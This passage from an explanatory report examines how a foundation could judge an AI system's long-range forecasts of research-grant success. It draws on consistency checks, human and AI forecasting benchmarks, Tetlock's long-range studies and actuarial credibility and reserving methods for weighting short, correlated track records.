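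These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small group of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The foundation wants to know whether one system's forecasts deserve trust, which is a narrower question. Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model by adjusting its answers to be more consistent. The model did better on the checks they had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

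Later results are also mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two checks that compare possible outcomes of the same event, such as Bitcoin being above $200,000 or above $220,000. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions with known answers, drawn from news reports. Its forecasts about events up to 2028 became 44% more consistent on the betting measure and 19% more consistent on a statistical one. This suggests that training on questions that are answered quickly can make long-term forecasts more consistent, but no one can yet say whether these forecasts also became more accurate.

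In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each forecasting question, had GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved accuracy, lowering the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

Yuan and colleagues' comparisons suggest that consistency by itself contributed little. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, without showing which one. A purely mathematical adjustment removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed every contradiction, but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. When they hid the reasoning from their own trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to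 have come from using the evidence in the reasoning.

### Stable, consistent and wrong

A useless system that answers 50% to every question can pass many of these checks, including the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the test on squared revisions, because its forecasts stay at 50% until the outcome, when the squared revision is always the required 0.25. It would fail the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, and it would answer 50% for the two events happening together.

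A more plausible system could also pass that test. Suppose it starts every project in a cohort of 100 at 60% because the applications are well written. After a year, it moves to 80% for the half that have published a preprint and to 40% for the rest. The forecasts still average 60%. Each squared revision is 0.04, which matches the fall in average uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.20, so the revisions are exactly the right size. The system could also answer every related question consistently. But if only 36 of the projects eventually succeed, its forecasts were far too high from the start.

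Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who reasons correctly from the wrong evidence will still pass their test, at least until the true outcomes are included in the calculation. The foundation therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one. A later section covers how it should respond to a failure.

The actual-versus-expected test can catch this system earlier because it uses real successes. The first-year count is again only weak evidence. But after two years, a cohort heading for 60 successes should have about 40, while one heading for 36 should have about 24. That gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Before blaming the system, staff would still need to check whether successes were arriving later than usual.

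## How accurate people and AI systems are as the delay grows

The foundation can spot a bad forecaster by checking revisions and consistency, but it can't use those checks to estimate how accurate a new AI system is likely to be on three-year questions. It needs that estimate before the system has a record of its own. It can base the estimate on forecasts by people, some of which are old enough to be scored 25 years later, and on contests between people and AI systems, which mostly cover weeks or months.

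### People's forecasts over 5 to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 professionals in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for political forecasts that no one could fully score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes the design. Both groups gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders.

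The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out implausible candidates such as Iceland. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasters told events from non-events. Their score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The second adviser in the earlier Brier score example, who gave 70% to 40 projects and 20% to the other 60, would score 0.75.

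| Forecasts | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons, and their lead widened as the delay grew. They had no advantage on borders. Actuaries measure skill as the improvement over always forecasting the average rate. By that measure, the published Brier scores across the three periods imply a skill of about 56% for specialists and 25% for generalists on nuclear weapons, and about 24% for specialists and 28% for generalists on borders.

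Tetlock and colleagues take their explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs the technology and a motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for reasons that differ from case to case. Over 25 years, specialists gave the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea) average chances of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave lower chances to Taiwan and South Korea, which could have built a bomb but didn't.

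Research funding probably lies between the two subjects. Some causes of failure recur, such as a team that can't recruit, but many projects fail for reasons specific to them.

The nuclear scores rest on very few events, and the five-year scores rest on only one, Pakistan's tests in 1998. India also tested that year, but the researchers had not asked the 1997 group about India. The specialists' 0.98 therefore mostly shows that those asked in 1997 thought Pakistan a likely case. The follow-up reports that acting on every five-year forecast of at least 30% would have caught 82% of the events, with 4% false alarms. Since there was one event and 11 specialists, the 82% seems to mean that nine of them gave Pakistan at least 30%.

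The specialists' lead over the generalists also depended on how history turned out. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years. If Iran had become one by 2022, their lead would have grown, but a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated that lead.

### Why scores get worse with time

In the original study, the forecasters' Brier scores rose (got worse) by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders. Part of that increase is unrelated to skill, because Brier scores are naturally low when events are rare, and only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true after five years, compared with five after 25 years. Someone who always stated the true average rate would have scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. That baseline rose about twice as fast as the forecasters' scores on these questions.

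The same effect will appear in the foundation's log. In cohort A, 10% of projects had succeeded after one year and 45% after three. Forecasting those rates for every project would give a baseline Brier score of 0.09 at one year and 0.2475 at three. If a system's score goes from 0.08 to 0.20 over that period, its raw score is much worse, but its skill relative to the baseline has risen from 11% to 19%. The foundation should compare the score at each checkpoint with the baseline for that age.

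Another part of long-range error is arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

At 3% a year, this gives 14% over five years, 26% over ten and 53% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to underestimate how fast such risks add up. The foundation can check an AI system for this mistake even when the yearly chance changes. Suppose the system gives a project a 10% chance of success in the first year and, if it hasn't yet succeeded, 22% in the second and 21% in the third. Its forecast for success within three years should be 1 − 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.79, or about 45%.

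### Forecasts about research

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a subject closer to the foundation's. They analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the results of studies. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, from more than 4,700 people according to the platform. Sixty-six of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

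On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. The surrogate index, described earlier, tended to underestimate effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help.

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were more confident in their own accuracy tended to be less accurate. In the test of experimental predictions described earlier, experts recognised which results they could predict, but they were judging how predictable each experiment was rather than how accurate they were themselves. A funder therefore has no reason to give extra weight to the reviewer who sounds most certain.

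That study covers subjects like the foundation's but doesn't isolate the effect of delay, which is hard to measure because people choose which long-range questions to ask. Staff at Open Philanthropy, for example, were about as accurate on their long-range grant forecasts as on their short-range ones. Prieto, who analysed those forecasts in 2022, suggested that investigators may avoid long-range forecasts about things that look hopelessly uncertain. If so, the long-range questions were easier, and the comparison hides the effect of delay.

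Bernard, who led the test of the surrogate index on nine long trials, avoided this problem in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. Using eight trials, he removed the index's average bias, leaving only the noise, and then compared forecasts of the same outcome made from different starting points. For example, he could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from two years of data or from six. The question is equally hard in both cases, so any difference in error comes from the length of the forecast.

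The squared error grew by 0.0009 squared standard deviations a year. Over 20 years that adds 0.018, a third of the variation in the long-term effects (0.054). On this estimate, noise builds up slowly, but the 95% interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031 a year. At the upper end, 20 years would add 0.062, and the forecasts would be worse than predicting the average effect every time.

Rethink Priorities also warns that researchers may choose to follow up the trials that looked most promising, which could make long-term effects seem easier to predict. The forecasts came from a statistical model, and the data cover only development programmes. The results give the foundation reason to doubt that accuracy must fall sharply after a year or two, but they don't provide a rate of decline that it can apply to an AI system.

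### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. It has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting and betting sites and more often concern one-off events.

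In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction 14% of the time. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't establish it either, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

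Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in this comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so today's AI systems answer different questions, and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Suppose superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on the old questions and an AI system scores 0.12 on new ones. If the new questions are harder by 0.03, the system is ahead, but if they are harder by only 0.01, it is behind. The adjustment becomes less reliable as the old forecasts age. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

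Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The company also argues that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. It suspects that AI systems partly follow the market prices they can see, a problem that a later section discusses.

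Good Judgment's earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a superforecaster who pointed out that one of the many systems tested will eventually beat the benchmark by chance. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above the superforecasters by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. The real chance is lower because the systems' luck is correlated. Luck also seems a less likely explanation when several systems reach the same level at about the same time.

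Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections to the old baseline and the lack of teamwork are reasonable and testable. Another contest has largely avoided both problems.

### FutureEval

The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 contest, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

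For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b / p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of zero means a tie. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the professionals gave 70%, the score is 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) = −15.4. The last column of the table translates each average score into a similar comparison.

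| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The spring result covers 99 questions and has a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer contest. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

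These results support the claim of parity better than ForecastBench does, because the professionals were current, worked together and answered the same questions as the AI systems. They also make one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July the company cited the large lead that Metaculus's professionals had held over AI systems in every contest, but the two contests of 2026 ended almost level.

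### How long the forecasts waited

FutureEval's spring questions opened between 7 January and 15 April 2026 and resolved by the end of May, so every forecast could be checked in under five months. Many of the questions were about the current month or quarter. On ForecastBench, a system typically joins the early leaderboard about ten days after making its forecasts and can appear on the main one after 50 days, so it can reach the top based on questions that resolved within weeks. Early in 2026, Good Judgment noted that the benchmark's longer-range questions were still pending.

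Longer records are scarce because bots first came close to the professionals' accuracy on forecasts made in the first months of 2026, and even the oldest of those forecasts is less than a year old. Anyone who wants to know how accurate current systems are over three years has to infer it from shorter forecasts.

Some longer records are now accumulating. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents political forecasts from three AI companies alongside expert forecasts, and readers can sort them by time horizon. Collections like this will become more useful as the questions resolve, if the publishers keep the original forecasts and record which system made each one.

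### Whether skill over weeks carries over to years

The best evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges comes from people. In Tetlock's study, specialists on nuclear weapons were more accurate than non-specialists at five years, and their lead was larger at 25. On borders, where specialists had no initial lead, accuracy fell faster. This suggests that whatever makes a forecaster good at five years also helps at 25, although the pattern comes from two subjects and a handful of events.

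DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. Some habits behind good forecasts, such as starting from how often similar things happen, should help over any period. An AI system that uses them in a four-month contest will probably also use them on a three-year question.

But short contests also reward skills that matter much less over three years. One FutureEval question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. By the time a question like that opens, much of the answer may already exist, so a bot that reads the latest reports quickly has an advantage. Fast searching helps much less with predicting the 2029 results of a project that starts in 2027, because those results don't exist yet.

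Assuming that little will change also works better over short periods. In the spring contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and Metaculus prompted its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo. The same assumption would work well for the foundation's system after one year, when only 10% of projects in cohort A had succeeded. After three years 45% had, and the system would have to identify which ones.

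Long-range outcomes can depend on different causes than short-range ones. Tetlock and colleagues mention Treisman's finding that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. A forecaster who follows the news closely may be best at predicting next month's vote, while one who studies incomes and institutions may be better at predicting the next 20 years. The ranking of AI systems could also change with the delay.

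A strong record over weeks seems to be good evidence that a system handles probabilities sensibly, but weaker evidence that it can choose between research projects. The foundation could test this with the series of older models suggested earlier, but it would need a lot of them. With ten models, the correlation between their one-year and three-year scores would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so ten models may provide less evidence than that figure assumes.

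### Disruptions and extreme outcomes

Short contests are also a poor test of how a system handles rare, disruptive events. Suppose an event that would upset most forecasts in a field, such as the collapse of its main funder, has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens during a four-month contest is less than 2%, but over three years it is 14%. A system that ignored such events could win several contests in a row before anyone noticed. When one did happen, many of the system's forecasts would fail together, as insurers' estimates did at the turn of the reserving cycle.

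The Brier score can also hide the weakness. Suppose one system gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors) are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, even though the second system's probability was 100 times lower. The logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, is 4.6 for the first system and 9.2 for the second. A foundation that cares about rare disasters should record both scores.

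Contests can also spare forecasters the penalty for their worst mistakes. Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the range a question allows, partly to avoid enormous negative scores. Its analysts acknowledge that this helps bots by excluding their worst numerical forecasts from scoring, although the website's controls prevent people from making similar errors. The rule makes sense for a contest, but a decision-maker would still want to know how often a system produces such forecasts.

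The answer scale in Tetlock's study had steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4% chance had to give the same answer as one who thought it practically impossible. The study can therefore show that specialists ranked countries well, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk 25 years ahead.

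Forecasts of AI progress show that whole groups can miss a fast change. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Five months later, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity. They had not yet clearly won, so the later dates could still be right, but all three groups seem to have expected slower progress.

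In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), an experienced forecaster, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had also doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting. He still thinks the first claim was probably true then, but he now considers the models close to top human performance. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, though the FutureEval results support his current view.

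This kind of error could affect the foundation. A project that looks too ambitious in 2027 may become feasible by 2029 if AI tools speed up the work, and a rival method may make a safe project pointless. An AI system that underestimates the pace of change would misjudge many applications at once. The foundation would not detect the problem by testing the system on questions that resolve within a few months, because the system could still score well on those.

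## How much weight a short track record deserves

Results from comparable forecasters give the foundation a prior estimate, which is what it would expect of a new AI system before seeing any of the system's own results. Suppose the system then has a Brier score of 0.14 on its first 40 resolved judgments, while comparable systems average 0.20. That gap is large. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* reports about the same scores for the best superforecasters and the rest of the crowd in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study. But 40 judgments aren't many, so part of the gap may be luck.

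Insurers faced the same problem when employers asked for premiums based on their own accident records. *Credibility*, a chapter of an online textbook on insurance mathematics, traces the first clear answer to 1914, when Mowbray proposed a size above which an employer's own record would count in full. His proposal did not settle how to treat smaller employers. In 1918 Whitney argued for a weighted average of the employer's record and everyone else's, and in the late 1960s Hans Bühlmann worked out what the weight should be.

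### Bühlmann's weight

The estimate is a mixture:

Estimate = Z × (the system's own average) + (1 − Z) × (the prior estimate)

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1. To find the best value, let v be the variance of single results around a system's true long-run average, and let a be the variance of those true averages between systems. The average of n independent results misses the system's true average with variance v/n. The prior estimate misses it with variance a. These two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the mixture is:

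Z²(v/n) + (1 − Z)²a

This is smallest when Z(v/n) = (1 − Z)a, which gives:

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v / a

So k is the number of results at which the system's own record and the prior estimate deserve equal weight. It is large when individual results are noisy or when systems differ little.

Suppose v is 0.04 and a is 0.001. Single scores then typically differ from a system's average by 0.2, and the systems' true averages typically differ from the overall average by about 0.03. The value of k is 0.04 / 0.001 = 40. With 40 judgments, Z is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.17. Either the record or the prior estimate alone would typically be off by 0.032, while the mixture is typically off by 0.022.

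The weight can also reverse a ranking. A system that scores 0.12 on 10 judgments gets Z = 0.2 and an estimate of 0.184. A second system that scores 0.15 on 120 judgments gets Z = 0.75 and an estimate of about 0.163, so the foundation should expect the second system to do better despite its worse average score.

### Judgments that fail together

The formula assumes that results are independent, but the back-tests of insurance reserves showed how strongly estimates can err together. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is v/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n results therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

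Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 40 judgments count as about 8 independent ones (40 / 4.9). Z falls to 8 / 48, or about 0.17, and the estimate rises to 0.19, which removes most of the system's apparent advantage.

Adding more judgments of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. If the 40 judgments came from five years, with eight in each and no correlation between years, they would count as about 24 independent ones. Z would then be 0.37 and the estimate 0.18.

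The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. In an earlier example, shared error moved a 40% success rate by 10 percentage points in a typical year, which implies a correlation between outcomes of about 0.04. If the scores had the same correlation, the 40 judgments would count as about 15 independent ones.

The foundation can't measure the correlation ρ from a single cohort. Until it has results from several years, it has to assume a plausible value and check how much the answer depends on it.

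### A prior estimate for an unfinished cohort

Bühlmann's weight applies to judgments that have resolved, and most of cohort C's haven't. It had 8 successes after one year, when 22.2% of the ultimate is normally visible. The chain-ladder method scales the 8 up to 36 and ignores everything else the foundation knows about its grants. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method keeps the 8 and uses a prior estimate for the part still to come:

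Estimate = successes so far + (1 − developed share) × prior estimate

Suppose 40% of the foundation's pre-AI grants succeeded. The prior estimate for 100 projects is then 40, and the method gives 8 + 0.778 × 40 = 39.1. Insurers traditionally find their prior estimate in a similar way. *The Bornhuetter-Ferguson Principle* (Schmidt and Zocher, 2008) explains that the original method multiplies the year's premiums by the share the insurer expects to pay out in claims.

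The result is also a weighted average of the chain-ladder estimate and the prior estimate, since 0.222 × 36 + 0.778 × 40 = 39.1. The weight on the cohort's own experience equals the developed share, so it rises from 22% after one year to 67% after two and 100% after three. One more early success would raise this estimate by 1 and the chain-ladder estimate by 4.5.

Like the chain-ladder method, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method relies on a stable development pattern, but an error in that pattern changes its estimate less. If only 15% of cohort C's successes appeared in the first year, the chain-ladder estimate should have been 53 instead of 36, and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate 42 instead of 39.

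### Why the system can't supply its own prior estimate

The AI system itself forecast 50 successes for cohort C. If the foundation used that number as the prior estimate, the result would be 8 + 0.778 × 50 = 46.9. This is 7.8 higher than before, even though the evidence is the same 8 successes, because 78% of any overestimate in the prior carries into the result.

Suppose staff want to know whether the system's forecast of 50 was too high. The early count alone points to 36, but an estimate of 46.9 would suggest that the forecast was nearly right. That estimate depends largely on the forecast being checked, so a forecast of 70 would have raised it to 62.4 with the same early count.

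The problem shrinks with time. If cohort C has 24 successes after two years, the prior estimates of 40 and 50 lead to revised estimates of 37.3 and 40.7. But the foundation most needs a fair estimate in the first year, when it has the least other evidence.

Staff can also spoil a prior estimate by accidentally counting the early results twice. Suppose they see the weak first year, lower their prior estimate from 40 to 37, and then apply the method. The result is 36.8, which is about 80% of the way from 40 to the chain-ladder estimate of 36. They think they have given the early results a weight of 22%, but the actual weight is about 80%. Mack (2000), in *Credible Claims Reserves*, warns that insurers often adjust their prior estimates in this way, and that his error formulas will probably not hold when they do.

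The foundation can avoid this by basing its prior estimate on grants that the system did not choose, and recording that estimate in its log before the first results arrive. The log should also include the system's forecast of 50 as the claim to be tested.

### How much the early results should count

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method does not use the 8 successes when it forecasts the rest. That seems too cautious, because a cohort with a weak first year is probably somewhat weaker overall. In 1976 Gunnar Benktander proposed a remedy that amounts to applying the method twice, with the first result as the prior estimate for the second. For cohort C this gives 8 + 0.778 × 39.1 = 38.4. Repeating the step indefinitely would lead to the chain-ladder estimate of 36.

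The second round can also be understood as a weighted average. For cohort C, the chain-ladder method predicts 28 more successes and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method predicts 31.1. Benktander's method gives the first number a weight equal to the developed share, 0.222, and the second number the remaining weight, which yields 30.4.

Mack calculated the typical error of each method for a volatile reinsurance business in which half of the claims had developed. The errors were 21.3% of premiums for Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 19.3% for the chain-ladder method, 17.3% for Benktander and 17.2% for the best possible mixture. In a more stable business, the errors were 6.2%, 5.4%, 4.9% and 4.9%, in the same order. Mack derived these figures from assumed variances instead of a back-test, so their accuracy depends on his assumptions.

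The best weight on the chain-ladder forecast of what is still to come is p / (p + t), where p is the developed share. The quantity t is large when cohorts develop erratically, and small when their totals vary a lot or the prior estimate is unreliable. Wüthrich (2007), in *Using a Bayesian Approach for Claims Reserving*, reaches a weight of the same form by a different route and connects it to Bühlmann's work. This is the credibility weight n / (n + k) with p in place of n and t in place of k.

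Estimating t is difficult with few cohorts. Hürlimann (2009), in *Credible Loss Ratio Claims Reserves*, avoids the problem by assuming that a cohort's total is as variable as the prior estimate of it. The best weight then depends only on the developed share:

Weight = p / (p + √p)

For cohort C this weight is about 0.32, and it never exceeds one half. In one of Hürlimann's examples, the youngest cohort had a developed share of 33%. Ignoring that cohort's own results when forecasting the rest made the expected squared error 24% larger than the minimum, and relying on them entirely made it 74% larger. Benktander's method gave an error within 0.2% of the minimum.

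The next table shows the four methods applied to cohort C. The typical errors come from Mack's formulas and three guesses: that cohort totals vary by about 11 successes, that the prior estimate of 40 is off by about 5, and that each eventual success has an independent 22.2% chance of appearing in the first year.

| Method | Weight on the chain-ladder forecast of the rest | Estimate, prior of 40 | Typical error | Estimate, AI's own prior of 50 |
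|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson | 0 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 46.9 |
| Benktander | 0.22 | 38.4 | 8.7 | 44.5 |
| Hürlimann | 0.32 | 38.1 | 8.5 | 43.4 |
| Chain-ladder | 1 | 36.0 | 11.8 | 36.0 |

Benktander's and Hürlimann's methods do about equally well here, and the foundation could use either. The source of the prior estimate matters more than the choice between them. With a prior estimate of 40, switching between the first three methods changes the resulting estimate by at most 1, while replacing 40 with the AI's forecast changes it by 5 to 8. All the errors are probably too low, because the formulas treat the development pattern as known, but the foundation has estimated it from two cohorts.

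### When the model changes

These weights also assume that the next judgment will come from the same system that earned the record. The simplest insurance models give a claim from 20 years ago the same weight as one from last year, but *Credibility* says the data often contradict this assumption. The foundation's problem is harder, because the developer may replace the AI system before even one three-year judgment resolves.

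An old version's record still helps in judging its successor, because versions from one developer probably share some strengths and weaknesses. Hierarchical credibility uses that record by grouping judgments into versions and versions into families. Let r be the correlation between the true averages of an old version and its successor, measured across many families. If versions vary equally around the same overall average, the best weight on the old record when judging the new version is r × Z.

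The record of 0.14 on 40 independent judgments had a Z of 0.5. If r is also 0.5, the old record gets a weight of 0.25, and the estimate for the new version is 0.185. Discounting for correlated judgments lowers the weight to about 0.08 and brings the estimate to 0.195, barely different from the estimate with no record. The old record's weight can't exceed r, however long the record is.

The 0.185 then becomes the prior estimate for the new version. Because the old record slightly reduces the uncertainty, k rises from 40 to about 46. If the new version scores 0.15 on its first 20 independent judgments, Z is 0.30 and the estimate moves to about 0.174. The foundation should also update the figure of 0.20 for comparable systems, since current systems may perform better than the average from two years ago.

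No one appears to have measured r for advice on research funding. The foundation could estimate it roughly by running the old and new versions on the same applications. Most of the record should carry over if the two versions give almost the same probabilities, but little of it should if they rank the projects very differently. Keeping the old version running for a while would also let the foundation score both versions on the same questions later. A change of prompt or tools calls for the same comparison.

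The same reasoning applies to a record on easier questions. With a system like the one in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the foundation could collect hundreds of resolved short-range forecasts within months and estimate short-range accuracy precisely. But when it judges three-year forecasts, the weight it gives that estimate can't exceed the correlation between short-range and long-range skill, which is also unknown.

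### Borrowing from peers

An insurer with little data can also learn from its competitors. Shi and Hartman (2014) tested this in *Credibility in Loss Reserving* with 15 large US insurers of commercial vehicles. They estimated each insurer's development factors from payments up to 1997 and pulled the factors towards the group average by different amounts. They then checked the resulting reserves against payments up to 2006.

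The measure was the share of the predicted range beyond the actual outcome, on whichever side was smaller. An outcome in the middle of the range scores 0.5, and one far outside it scores close to zero. The strongest pull towards the average worked best for 7 of the 15 insurers, while using each insurer's data alone worked best for only 2.

But strong pooling made some insurers' scores much worse. It improved one insurer's score from 0.007 to 0.362 but reduced another's from 0.291 to 0.003. It also lowered one insurer's estimated reserve by more than a third, and that insurer's score fell from 0.155 to zero. Milder pooling improved nine of the 15 scores, and the largest drop was from 0.250 to 0.164. Shi and Hartman conclude that the actuary should judge how much to pool. In their data, milder pooling looks like the safer choice for anyone who doesn't know whether they resemble the group.

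The foundation could apply this to its first development factor, which is 3.0 and comes from only two cohorts. If similar funders average 2.4 and the foundation weights the two numbers equally, the factor becomes 2.7 and the chain-ladder estimate for cohort C drops from 36 to 32.4. The foundation could also pool the accuracy scores of AI systems across funders, but this could hurt a specialised system that differs from its peers, just as pooling hurt some insurers.

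### How many questions it takes to rank forecasters

The foundation may also want to know which of two systems is better. Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and several worse ones, who add random noise to it. In each of 1,000 runs, the computer drew true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew outcomes from them.

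The noisiest forecaster was off by about 12.5 percentage points on average and had a Brier score of 0.196, compared with 0.167 for the perfect one. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster beat the noisiest one 92% of the time. It beat a forecaster with half as much noise, which was off by about 6.5 points, only about 76% of the time.

Showing that the difference was more than luck took more questions. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* estimates that an 80% chance of a significant result requires about 200.

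A reader gave a quick check in a comment on *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a repost of the simulation. In the reader's example, each event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and another always says 55%. The worse forecaster still has a 24% chance of looking better after 51 questions, and an 8% chance after 201.

These figures assume independent questions. When two systems answer the same questions, an event that hurts both systems' scores partly cancels out of the comparison, but some correlation usually remains. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a cohort of 100 projects count as about 50 independent ones, so the foundation needs four cohorts to reach 200. With one cohort a year and a three-year wait for outcomes, that takes six years.

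When two systems cost the same, the foundation can pick the one with the better estimate, even without a significant result. That choice is likely to be right when the difference is large. Stronger evidence matters when one system costs much more, or when changing systems would mean starting a new record.

Choosing the best of many systems is harder than choosing the better of two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests of 100 questions. When two forecasters competed, one whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points won 78% of the time against one typically off by 15. Aldous then entered 300 forecasters, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won.

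This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters scatter around the true probabilities, and among so many of them a few will be lucky enough to err in the right direction on most questions. When even the best contestants were off by 15 points, they did have the highest chance of winning, but many winners were still less accurate contestants. Aldous acknowledges that the model exaggerates the variety among forecasters, because real ones often share evidence and make similar mistakes.

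A foundation that compares ten systems should therefore expect the winner to do worse next year than its record suggests. If all ten have equally long records, Bühlmann's weight keeps them in the same order but shrinks the gaps between their scores. The foundation should also avoid promising a contract to whichever system scores best. Aldous notes that contestants who care only about winning do better by misstating their probabilities, even under a scoring rule that otherwise rewards honesty.

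### Few systems and rare errors

One objection is that k is itself hard to estimate. The usual method estimates the variance between systems by subtracting v/n, the part that chance would produce, from the variance of their observed averages. *Credibility* gives an example with two companies that both averaged 8 over three years. The variance of their averages is 0 and the variance of single years is 22.5, so the estimated variance between companies is 0 − 22.5 / 3 = −7.5. A variance can't be negative, and the chapter advises abandoning the method in such cases.

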